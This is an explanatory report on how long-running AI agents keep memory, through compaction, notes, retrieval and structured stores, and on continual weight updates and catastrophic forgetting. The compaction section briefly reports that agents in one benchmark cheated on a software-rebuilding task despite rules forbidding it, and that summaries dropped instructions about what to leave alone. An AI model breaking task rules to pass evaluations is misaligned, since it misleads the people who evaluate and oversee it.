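Learned skills reduce what the agent must store. Once an agent has worked out how to launch a training job, it can save the procedure as a short program and throw away the record of its failed attempts. Hou and colleagues describe two similar systems. Voyager writes programs and keeps them in a growing library. SKILL0 first collects skills in a library and then trains them into the model's weights. Learning can also improve memory directly. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* describes methods that train agents to decide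 what to keep, update and discard, so that their memory stays within a fixed size even on long tasks.

Updating a model's weights as it learns makes it harder to serve to users. A provider normally serves many customers from one shared copy of the weights and handles their requests in batches. If every agent's weights changed with its own experience, the provider would have to store a separate version for each agent and load the right one for every request. An update also makes the agent's KV cache outdated, because the old weights produced it. The provider must then recompute the cache or keep using one that no longer quite matches the model.

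A small add-on to the weights would reduce the storage problem. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) suggest that long-term memory might be a module of this kind, such as a LoRA adapter, which adjusts a model's behaviour through a relatively small set of extra numbers. The provider would still have to track one adapter per agent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists how to combine stored experience with weight updates among the field's open challenges.

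These links are a good reason to design memory, learning and hardware together, but they don't all support the claim that each has to improve. That claim requires what economists call complements, goods that become more valuable when you have more of the other, like printers and ink. Long contexts and chip memory are complements, since a long context is no use on a chip that can't hold it. But learned skills and stored records are partly substitutes, meaning that having more of one makes the other less valuable, since an agent that has learned a skill needs fewer records.

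### Three ways the factors might combine

Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for memory, 0.5 for learning and 0.8 for hardware on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means it has everything a months-long run needs from that factor. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the factors on such a scale, but we can use them to see how much the agent's overall readiness depends on the way the factors combine.

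The simplest possibility is that the weakest component determines the overall score. Hendrycks and colleagues favour this view, comparing an artificial mind to an engine held back by its worst components. In this case the overall score is 0.5, the score for learning, and improving memory or hardware would not raise it.

Another possibility is that the factors multiply. Suppose a run succeeds only if the agent retains a crucial fact, solves a new kind of problem and gets its chips on time, with independent chances of 90%, 50% and 80%. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Improving any factor would raise that chance, but an equal improvement to the weakest would raise it most.

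Finally, the result might be an average, with each factor contributing an equal share regardless of the others. The average here is 0.73. Strength in one factor fully offsets weakness in another, so each is equally worth improving.

| | Weakest link | Multiplication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting result | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Gain from adding 0.1 to memory | 0 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Gain from adding 0.1 to learning | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.033 |
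| Gain from adding 0.1 to hardware | 0 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Gain from adding 0.1 to all three | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.100 |

Under the weakest-link model, memory, learning and hardware all have to improve only if the run needs a result above 0.9, the agent's best current score. Raising learning alone improves the result until learning reaches 0.8, when hardware becomes an equal limit. The case for improving all three together therefore depends on agents falling short in every factor, not just on the weakest-link model.

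Suppose that a months-long run needs a result of 0.85, and that someone solves learning completely, raising its score to 1. The weakest-link result rises to 0.8 and the multiplied result to 0.72, which are both still too low. The average rises to 0.9, which is high enough for the run to succeed. So for the same scores, whether a single breakthrough is enough can depend entirely on how the factors combine.

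The three models belong to one mathematical family. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses it to ask how far an AI system's strengths should offset its weaknesses. For three scores a, b and c, the formula is:

combined score = ((a^p + b^p + c^p) / 3)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. The geometric mean therefore ranks possible improvements in the same order as multiplying the scores does. As p falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest score. In the example, the geometric mean of 0.71 is close to the ordinary average of 0.73 because the three scores are fairly similar.

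The choice of average matters much more when scores are very uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a model from 2025, on ten abilities and averaged the results, even though they had compared intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. Fourati recalculated the total and got 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with a still stricter average.

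The 16% figure is somewhat unreliable because it depends on how Fourati handled a score of zero. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth. Using one thousandth would have roughly doubled the result to about 32%, without any change in GPT-5. The multiplication model has the same problem when applied to long runs. If an agent can barely learn, the result depends heavily on exactly how little it can learn, which is very hard to measure.

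### Could enough of one make up for another?

The argument that memory, learning and hardware have to improve together fails if they are mainly substitutes for one another, and there is a serious case that they are. Hou and colleagues report that some researchers see continual learning as a systems problem. These researchers argue that, with enough context and computation, a system made of several models, a memory and a search tool will behave just like one that learns, even if no single part of it has learned anything.

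Cheap computing could also stand in for good memory. The 90-day run described earlier leaves a record of 260 million tokens. Without well-organised notes, the agent could divide the record among about 300 helper agents before each important decision and ask each to report anything relevant in its part. This would be very wasteful at today's prices, but might be routine if inference became a thousand times cheaper. Even then, a helper that sees only its own part could miss a fact that matters only in combination with a fact in another part.

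In the ten-day reproduction by Nijkamp and colleagues, one kind of improvement also partly substituted for another. Written rules replaced what might otherwise have been changes to the weights, and good direction reduced the need for hardware. Three worker agents had left the larger model training at 958 seconds per step without finding out why it was so slow. The main agent then listed and ranked six possible causes and sent a worker new instructions every half hour. Within one session the time per step fell to 180 seconds, a gain that would otherwise have required roughly five times as much computing power. However, this saving was on the chips that trained the model under study, so it is little evidence of how much computing power the agent itself needs.

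Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this kind of argument. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, and their main example is using huge context windows in place of long-term memory. They say this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and ultimately fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Their reply is persuasive about context windows, and the successful long runs of 2026 don't refute it, because those agents relied on files and shared records to work beyond their windows. But those runs do show that agents can accomplish a lot with a simple workaround. A later section takes up the separate dispute over whether notes can fully replace weight updates.

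Both sides could be right, but about runs of different lengths. Notes might make up for a lack of learning over ten days, when the agent has gathered a few dozen lessons. They might fail over a hundred days, when it has gathered thousands and can't tell which ones apply. The factors would then be substitutes in short runs and complements in long ones, and success over ten days would be weaker evidence of success over months than it seems.

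Improving two factors separately and then together could show whether they are complements or substitutes. Suppose an agent completes 20% of a set of long tasks, and either better memory or a larger computing budget alone raises this to 30%. If neither improvement affected the other's benefit, both together should give about 40%. A result of 55% would suggest complements, because each improvement helps more when combined with the other, while 32% would suggest substitutes, because either one alone already provides most of the benefit.

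The experimenters would have to choose their measure in advance. A rise from 20% to 30% is a gain of ten percentage points, or of one half. Two such gains would lead to 40% on the first measure and 45% on the second, so a result of 43% would look like complements on the first and substitutes on the second. Success rates near 0% or 100% would be even harder to interpret, because the agent would have little room to get worse or better.

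A more direct test is to remove an agent's notes and then increase its computing budget. If notes and computing are substitutes, the agent's success rate should recover at some affordable budget, but if they are complements, it should plateau below its original level however much the experimenters spend. To isolate the contribution of learning, Nijkamp and colleagues propose using a system like theirs as the baseline. Under their proposal, a method that updates weights should have to retain more of a long campaign across resets than an agent that only writes things down.

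## How do agents remember across a long run, and where does memory fail?

To carry information through a long run, an agent can keep notes, search past records or look up current facts in a structured store, and the harness can summarise old context. Developers can also train a model to manage its own memory. These methods work fairly well for facts that stay the same, but much less well for facts that change.

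In the earlier example of a ten-day reproduction, one setting the agent must keep track of is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the image classifier. On day one, the agent reads in the paper that the rate should be 0.1. On day four, the person in charge tells the agent that this was a misprint for 0.01. On day eight, the agent switches to a training method that has no learning rate. The agent's memory has to store 0.1, supply it when a script needs it, replace it with 0.01 and finally drop the setting.

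| Method | What it holds | When the agent reads it | How the learning rate can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of older context | At every step, since the summary stays in the context | The summary omits the correction, and the agent goes back to the paper's 0.1 |
| Notes | Text files that the agent writes and edits | At the start of a session, or when it opens a file | The agent corrects one file and leaves 0.1 in another |
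| Search | Past records, old and new | When a query matches them | The search returns both values |
| Structured store | One current value for each named fact | When it looks up that name | The correction goes under another name, so 0.1 stays current |
| Trained memory | Whatever training has taught the model to keep | Usually at every step | The model drops the correction while rewriting its memory |

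### Why not keep everything in the context window?

A 90-day run would not fit in any current context window, but a run of a few hours might. If it did, the agent could keep both messages about the learning rate in context and would need no other memory.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable, even on simple tasks, as the input grew. The best models have since become much better at finding a passage in a long text. In one hard test of this, MRCR v2, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must give the reply to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reported scores at or near a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Gemini 3 Pro. By October the top score was 98%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, according to AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026), a page that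 collects benchmark results.

Models are less reliable when they have to reason about what they find. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of connected items hidden in long texts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens, 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini's decline could be due to chance, but neither model did well at any length.

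*LEAPS* (2026) is more relevant to the learning rate because it tests state tracking, or following something as it changes. Across 30 models and inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, state tracking got significantly worse as the input grew. Some models that performed similarly on recall tests differed in state tracking. The decline can also start early, as in *General Decision Models* (2026), where DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

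An agent with its full history in context will probably find the message about 0.01 if someone asks for it, but it is less likely to apply 0.01 every time it writes a new script.

### What compaction loses

In compaction, the model itself writes the summary. The harness then starts a fresh context containing the summary and, in designs such as the one in *CompactionRL* (2026), the last few turns word for word. The next compaction summarises that summary along with the newer work. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is the agent's only record of the stretch it replaces. If a summary omits a corrected learning rate, for example, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent finds it elsewhere. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), the agent also can't tell from the summary alone that anything is missing.

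The timing of compaction also affects what an agent remembers. Most harnesses compact when the context window is nearly full, but some do so at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web search in which a fixed-interval summary dropped four facts the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much summarising an agent's history reduces its success, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful attempt a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had a model summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish the task from the summary, with no more steps than the original attempt had needed. It succeeded 57% of the time on average across twelve summarising models, and 69% of the time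 with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

These figures probably overstate the loss in ordinary use. The step limit leaves no time to redo anything, whereas a real agent can often repeat a search. Some of the failures would have happened even without compaction. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has about an even chance of solving it three times in a row, so the 200 tasks must include some that it can't solve reliably.

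The effect of compaction timing depended on the kind of work. On web searches, success fell from 53% when compaction came early to 35% when it came late, while on coding tasks it rose from 64% to 86%. A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so it has more findings to lose as it goes on, but a coding agent's progress is in its files. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by removing the coding agent's history without giving it a summary. When they did this three-quarters of the way through, the agent still finished 72% of the tasks if it kept its files, but 16% if they reset the files too.

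This also explains why *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects. Its agents spent hours reproducing papers, rebuilding software and training small models, and kept their work on disk. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. The setting made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. No other method, including one that saved the full transcript for the agent to consult, beat an ordinary summary. With only a few tasks and two runs of each, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

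But the summaries lost rules. The software task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and don't base the new program on the old one. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the harness gave the model an explicit instruction to preserve constraints.

About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions. If each summary had dropped every remaining rule with the same 31% chance, only about 3% would have survived. One reason for the difference is that some models omitted far more rules than others. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The lost rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

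Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent will therefore probably keep using the corrected learning rate once it has put it in the training script. It is much more likely to lose an instruction not to touch the test images, because its files wouldn't contain a record of that instruction.

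### Notes that the agent keeps

An agent that writes notes decides for itself what to record, and the notes outlast any one context. The simplest kind is a single progress file that the agent reads at the start of each session. (Notes that record lessons and skills are a subject for a later section.)

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, built a more elaborate version called SoMem. It saves every exchange unchanged. The agent then writes documents on particular topics, giving each statement a date and a link to the exchange that supports it. Ordinary software checks the links, rejects faulty edits and builds a timeline from the dates. A short file of essentials and the most recent entries go into the context for every question. The agent has to search or open a file for everything else.

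With SoMem, the agent would record a learning rate of 0.1 under "training settings" and change it to 0.01 on day four. It could still check the original message. But a second document about early results might also give 0.1, and no software would flag it for correction. On day eight, the agent would have to remember to delete the setting from both documents.

Accuracy fell when Fu and colleagues removed either the saved originals or the topic documents, and it fell further without the originals. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that rewrote its text memory every night under a size limit. Over ten nights, the limit removed about 52 details but never a whole entry. In the example, the agent might still have a note that someone corrected the learning rate, but not the number. The agent in the experiment recalled between 59% and 89% of the material tested, and its recall was no worse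 for older material than for newer.

### Search returns old facts as well as new ones

Some searches of stored records match words. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software computes an embedding for each record when it saves it, and another for the query when the agent searches. It then compares them, usually with this formula:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

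Here a and b are the two embeddings. The score is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction, and the software returns the records with the highest scores.

This works badly when facts change. "The learning rate is 0.1" and "the learning rate is 0.01" are almost the same sentence, so both match the query about equally well, and the formula doesn't indicate which is current.

A model that receives both an old fact and its replacement can still answer with the old one, even when the newer fact is clearly marked. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered the statements they gave to models and told the models that a higher number replaced a lower one. For each of 74 questions, they first supplied the newest fact with three unrelated statements, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to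 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 88% for Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer was the obsolete one.

Both models are small and dated, and the larger, newer one did much better. Many of the obsolete facts were also true in the real world, which gave them an advantage over the updates. For example, the models first read, correctly, that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and then had to accept that Thomas Kyd did. The effect might be weaker for a learning rate, which has no well-known correct value.

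When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest fact was present every time.

### Stores that replace outdated facts

A structured store avoids this problem by recording each fact under a name, called a key. The agent saves the value 0.1 under the key "learning rate". When the correction arrives, the software replaces the value under that key. This policy, called last write wins, leaves only one value to retrieve.

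Replacing an old value in memory does not correct the facts that depend on it. If the agent calculated on day two that training would take 30 hours at a rate of 0.1, and the rate then changes, that estimate is wrong as well. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes StateMem, a store designed to handle such cases. A model reads each message, extracts facts and records which ones depend on which. When a new fact replaces an old one, the software marks the old one as superseded and flags everything that depended on it for rechecking. The agent then sees only the facts that have not been superseded, along with the flags.

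Fan and colleagues tested it on 234 invented conversations in which facts change and a careless reader would give an outdated answer. Most of the conversations were only about 3,000 tokens long, and the longest were about 15,000. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 15% of the questions correctly with the whole conversation in its context window. The best existing method reached 21%, and StateMem 36%. The conversations were designed to cause mistakes and the model had its reasoning turned off, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday accuracy. But conversations this short fit in the context window, so a lack of space can't have caused the errors.

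A memory store also needs a way to decide which sources may change a stored fact. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) notes that conflicting values can come from users, tools, retrieved documents or out-of-date trackers. For example, a forum post that gives the learning rate as 0.5 should not overwrite the value given by the person in charge.

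### When memory is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with outdated memories could do worse than one with no memory. In each of 50 simulated runs, an agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks, split into four phases of 40. In the third phase, the tools that had worked stopped working without warning, and others worked instead.

| Memory policy | Success after the reversal |
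|---|---|
| Append-only (keep everything) | 21% |
| Last write wins | 21% |
| No memory | 31% |
| Forget everything after a detected failure | 80% |
| Reset at the exact moment of the change | 81% |
| TEPA | 95% |

The agent with append-only memory kept choosing the old tool based on its old records. Last-write-wins memory did no better because, in this test, it recorded only successes. The old tool never succeeded again, so the agent never overwrote the record of its earlier success.

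Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when this happens. Let q be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated fact, η the chance that it then follows it, and b the gain in success from memories that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

q × η > b

For example, if an agent retrieves an outdated fact 80% of the time and follows it in half of those cases, its success rate falls by 40 percentage points. Its other memories would have to add at least 40 points to offset the loss.

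TEPA is a store that withdraws a record when the evidence turns against it. It counts how often each record has led to success (s) and failure (f), and estimates the record's reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It withdraws a record when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five uses. By this rule alone, a record with 20 successes would need 49 failures before it was withdrawn, which is much too slow. A second rule therefore counts only recent uses and can withdraw the record after a few failures in a row. The withdrawn record stays in an archive, so the agent can bring it back if conditions change again.

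The test's main weakness is that it used no language model. A script followed the retrieved record mechanically, whereas a capable model would probably notice that a tool kept failing and try another. Zhou and colleagues got almost the same results when the agent had to open real files with real software, but a script made those choices too. So the figures of 21% and 31% show that append-only memory can do harm, but not how much it harms an agent in 2026.

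Their test with an actual model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave more mixed results. It used statements that explicitly replaced earlier ones, as the message about the misprint does. TEPA and last write wins both scored 89%, against 58% for append-only memory, so plain overwriting is enough when someone tells the agent the new value. But with a much longer history of about 262,000 tokens, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory 35%. On questions that required combining facts, TEPA scored 4% and append-only memory 8%. Those tests had at most 100 questions each, but they suggest that keeping facts up to date helps little if the agent can't find the right ones.

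TEPA also depends on recognising that two records are about the same thing. When Zhou and colleagues scrambled 20% of the keys, its success rate after the reversal fell from 95% to 78%. A real agent could easily cause the same problem by saving one value under "learning rate" and the next under "lr".

### Training a model to manage its memory

A model can learn what to keep in memory through reinforcement learning, instead of following fixed rules. The model tries many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward, including what the model writes to its memory.

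*Uni-Mem* (2026) describes how the main memory systems differ. MEM1 keeps a short internal state and rewrites all of it every turn. MemAgent reads a long text in chunks, overwrites a fixed-length memory after each one, and answers from the final version. Memory-R1 and Mem-α keep an external store and learn which entries to add or change, but search it with a fixed method. *Uni-Mem* also trains the search, which improved its scores by 4.5 and 4.0 points on two sets of stored memories.

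The reward determines what such a model learns to keep. *CMI-Mem* (2026) explains that Memory-R1 is rewarded when the model later answers questions correctly. This is a weak signal because one answer reveals little about which of many edits mattered. *RECAP* (2026) instead gives a summary a higher reward the closer the agent's next-action probabilities are to those it would have with the full history. If an agent would write the value 0.01 into a script after reading the full history but 0.1 after reading the summary, the summary would earn less reward. However, a summary could still omit an instruction that doesn't affect the next few actions without much penalty.

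Agents that rewrite their memory at every step can lose information within a few steps. *AMBER* (2026) tracked whether a web-browsing agent's memory retained error messages about invalid actions. Two steps after an error, only 26% of memories still contained the message, and after five steps fewer than 1% did. Agents that rewrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that could only add to theirs.

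This seems to contradict the reversal test, where keeping everything was the worst policy, but the two involve different kinds of facts. An invalid action usually stays invalid, so an old record of it remains useful, while an old record of which tool works can become misleading. SoMem, StateMem and TEPA all handle this by keeping the old record separate from the current one.

### What memory benchmarks measure

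The two best-known tests of long-term memory are nearly solved. LoCoMo consists of questions about conversations spread over many sessions. LongMemEval is similar, with histories of about 115,000 tokens, and includes facts that change and questions that can't be answered from the history. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports scores of 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval.

Small differences between systems on these tests mean little. *Agent Zero Memory* lists Mem0, a widely used memory system, at 92.5% on LoCoMo, but Fu and colleagues measured 80.3% with a different model. In their comparison, SoMem scored 89.0%, and the same model given the entire history scored 84.2%. Most of the older memory systems scored lower than the model with the entire history, so adding one of them would have made the agent less accurate on histories that fit in the context window.

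BEAM is harder, and its longest histories reach 10 million tokens. On the 100,000-token version, SoMem had the best overall score in the same comparison, at 54%, against 51% when the model was given the full history. But on questions about updated facts, SoMem scored 49%, compared with 50% for the full history and 59% for Mem0. The 400 questions are split across ten abilities, so these gaps are uncertain. Still, none of the seven memory systems scored above 59% on updated facts.

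All three benchmarks test memory with questions, but an agent on a long run has to act on what it remembers. It might correctly answer "0.01" when asked for the learning rate, yet start a training job at 0.1 because it copied an old script. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, a test that checks what the agent did and whether it used the latest value.

### More research on storing than on discarding

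*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information between sessions. It records which stages in the life of a stored item each work covers, and a work can count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used a record | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
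| Rolling back decisions based on a bad record | 27 | 6% |

The true imbalance may be larger, because Ding and colleagues aimed most of their searches at the neglected stages. A second person independently coded 236 of the works and agreed fairly well about the stages, with an agreement score of 0.82. The survey does not cover all the relevant work. Attention is also shifting, as the share of works dealing with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

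Researchers may have neglected forgetting because it is easy or rarely needed, so a count of papers doesn't show which part of memory works worst. The survey found 160 works on whether an agent can change a record, but much less on dealing with the consequences of a change. When the agent learns on day four that 0.1 was a misprint, it can easily correct the value, but it also has to find every experiment it ran at 0.1 and discard or repeat the results. None of the 435 works reported how often agents recover from a corrupted record, or how much work recovery takes.

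### Is storage, retrieval or revision the weak point?

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes how to find where a memory system fails. Researchers first test the agent normally, then replace its search with one that always finds the relevant notes, and finally give the model the relevant evidence directly. Suppose accuracy is 60%, 75% and 90% in the three tests. Search failures then account for 15 points of error, poor notes for another 15, and failure to use the evidence for the remaining 10.

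Studies that classify errors this way disagree about the main cause. *EvalMem* (2026) examined seven memory systems on three datasets and found that retrieval was the most common point of failure in every case. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), three systems had already retrieved the right memory in 61% to 62% of their errors. The disagreement probably comes from the test questions. *EvalMem* relies largely on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, where most of the difficulty is in finding a fact. *MemSyco-Bench* includes cases where a memory conflicts with other evidence or is no longer valid, so a system that finds the memory must still judge whether to use it.

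Fan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 LongMemEval questions with all the necessary evidence in the prompt, so retrieval could not fail. The model got 36 wrong. The largest group of errors was 16 answers that used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts, but these made up only about 5% of all the questions.

For long runs, revising memories looks like a weaker point than storing or retrieving them. An agent that works for weeks will change many settings, plans and conclusions, and a 5% error rate per question would soon matter if later work relied on the wrong values. Better storage and retrieval don't solve this, and can make it worse by bringing back more outdated facts.

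Storage has one serious weakness, which is that instructions can be lost during compaction. This should be fairly easy to fix, because a harness can keep the instructions in a file and reinsert them after every summary. Retrieval works well for single facts but still works poorly when an agent has to combine several facts from a very long history.

The case for revision rests mostly on tests of small or older models with short, artificial histories. Obsolete facts misled Qwen3-14B much less than Qwen2.5-7B, so stronger models may already make fewer of these mistakes. A useful test would repeat the experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues on the best models of late 2026, using facts with no familiar answer that change dozens of times during a run.

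## Can a model's weights be updated from its own experience?

Developers can update a model's weights from its experience in use. The company behind the coding tool Cursor does this as often as every five hours, using sessions pooled from many users. Updating the weights from a single long run while it is still going appears to be confined to research. Training on new experience tends to damage what the model had already learned, and experience rarely shows which actions were right.

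### Why new training overwrites old skill

Suppose a tiny model with two weights predicts how many hours a training job will take:

hours = w₁ + w₂ × (1 if the job uses fast chips, 0 if it uses ordinary ones)

So far the model has trained only on fast-chip jobs, which take two hours, and training has set both weights to 1. It correctly predicts 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

The model now trains on three-hour jobs that use ordinary chips. It predicts one hour, which is two hours too low. Each training step changes a weight by a fraction of the error, here half, multiplied by that weight's input. The input for w₂ is 0 on these jobs, so only w₁ changes.

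| Training steps on ordinary chips | w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary chips (correct: 3) | Fast chips (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Many | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The model has learned the new task perfectly but can no longer do the old one, and now predicts that fast chips make a job slower. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The model is large enough for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but nothing in the new examples pushes w₂ towards −1.

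Language models, which have billions of weights, have the same problem. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a standard model, every weight in certain layers helps to process every token, so training on one fact can change the answers to unrelated questions. Hou and colleagues describe a study of models with one to seven billion weights in which further training degraded factual knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with greater losses in the larger models. Some of the measured loss may be recoverable, because another study they cite found that a model can keep the underlying knowledge but stop applying it to the old task.

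### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. If the tiny model alternates between ordinary and fast chips, one round moves its weights from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. After ten rounds they are about 2.9 and −0.9, close to the values that solve both tasks.

Replay also works on language models. Hou and colleagues describe a method that mixes a small share of the original training text into the new text and raises the learning rate again at the start of the new training. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new material this way with almost no drop in performance on the old material.

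The drawback of rehearsal is that the developer has to keep the old data and go on training on it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that the amount of rehearsal needed grows as the model gains experience. A company that rents a model usually has no access to the original training data.

A different approach penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. In simplified form, training minimises:

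error on the new task + λ × the sum, over all weights, of importance × (change in the weight)²

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. In the example, both weights matter equally for fast chips. If λ and both importance scores are 1, and the error is squared, training settles at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model then predicts two hours for ordinary chips and three for fast ones, so it is an hour out on both. Raising λ reduces forgetting but also reduces learning. Training with this penalty never reaches w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, because it penalizes each weight's change separately, even where two changes would cancel out. It also requires storing an old value and an importance score for every weight.

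### Adding adapters or memory slots

Developers can instead leave the old weights unchanged and train new ones. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have about 65,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. An adapter therefore takes few resources to train and store, but Transformer notes that it can't handle larger changes in skill.

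An adapter also protects the old skill only when the adapter is switched off, so someone has to know which adapter each job needs. In the example, an adapter that adds 2 to w₁ gives the right answer for ordinary chips, but if it stays on for fast chips, the model predicts four hours, just as it did after ordinary training.

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid that choice by giving the model a large table of small memory slots. They replaced part of one layer, in a model with 1.3 billion weights, with a table of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few dozen to a hundred or so. When a new fact arrives, the method changes only the slots that this fact uses and other text rarely does. It scores each slot as follows:

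score = share of lookups that go to the slot × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that accounts for 3% of the lookups but was used in all 1,000 batches scores 0, while one that accounts for 1% and was used in only nine scores about 0.046. Training then changes the 500 slots with the highest scores.

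Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using batches of paraphrases, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% when they trained only a sparse set of slots. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. It still forgot a lot when they trained every slot that a fact used, so the method depends on scoring the slots to choose which ones to train.

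The main drawback is that few models have such slots. Goyal and colleagues added them to an existing model with half a billion weights by removing parts of three layers. This damaged the model, which then needed general training to recover before it could learn anything new. After that, sparse updates caused less forgetting than training all the weights, though the best way to choose slots differed between two sets of questions.

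In both experiments, the models learned facts. The agent described earlier, which tested its code at only one setting, would need to learn a habit of testing more widely. That habit may involve far more of a model than a few hundred slots, so these results provide little evidence about whether sparse updates could teach it.

### Training on the current input

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is reading. In Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, a model with three billion weights can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it adjusts weights in the last quarter of its layers so that they would have predicted those tokens better:

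new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the prediction error

The model updates weights in some of its layers as it reads, using the gradient, which shows how its error changes as each weight changes. It makes 128 updates over 128,000 tokens, so text it can no longer see still affects its predictions. Each of these layers also contains a block of weights that stays fixed, to protect earlier knowledge. The original training prepares the model for this by minimising its error after such updates rather than before them.

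The model predicted long texts slightly better than a standard model that attends to all the earlier text, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. But it was very bad at recalling exact details. The table shows how often it could repeat a pass key hidden in the text, next to the chance that a randomly placed key falls within the last 8,000 tokens.

| Length of text | Key recalled | Chance that the key is still in view |
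|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 12.5% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% |

A model with the same 8,000-token view and no weight updates recalled the key about as well, which suggests that the updates stored nothing usable about the key itself. The standard model recalled it 99% of the time at the longest length. An agent that relied on this method to remember a learning rate of 0.01 would probably lose it within a few minutes, so the agent would still need notes.

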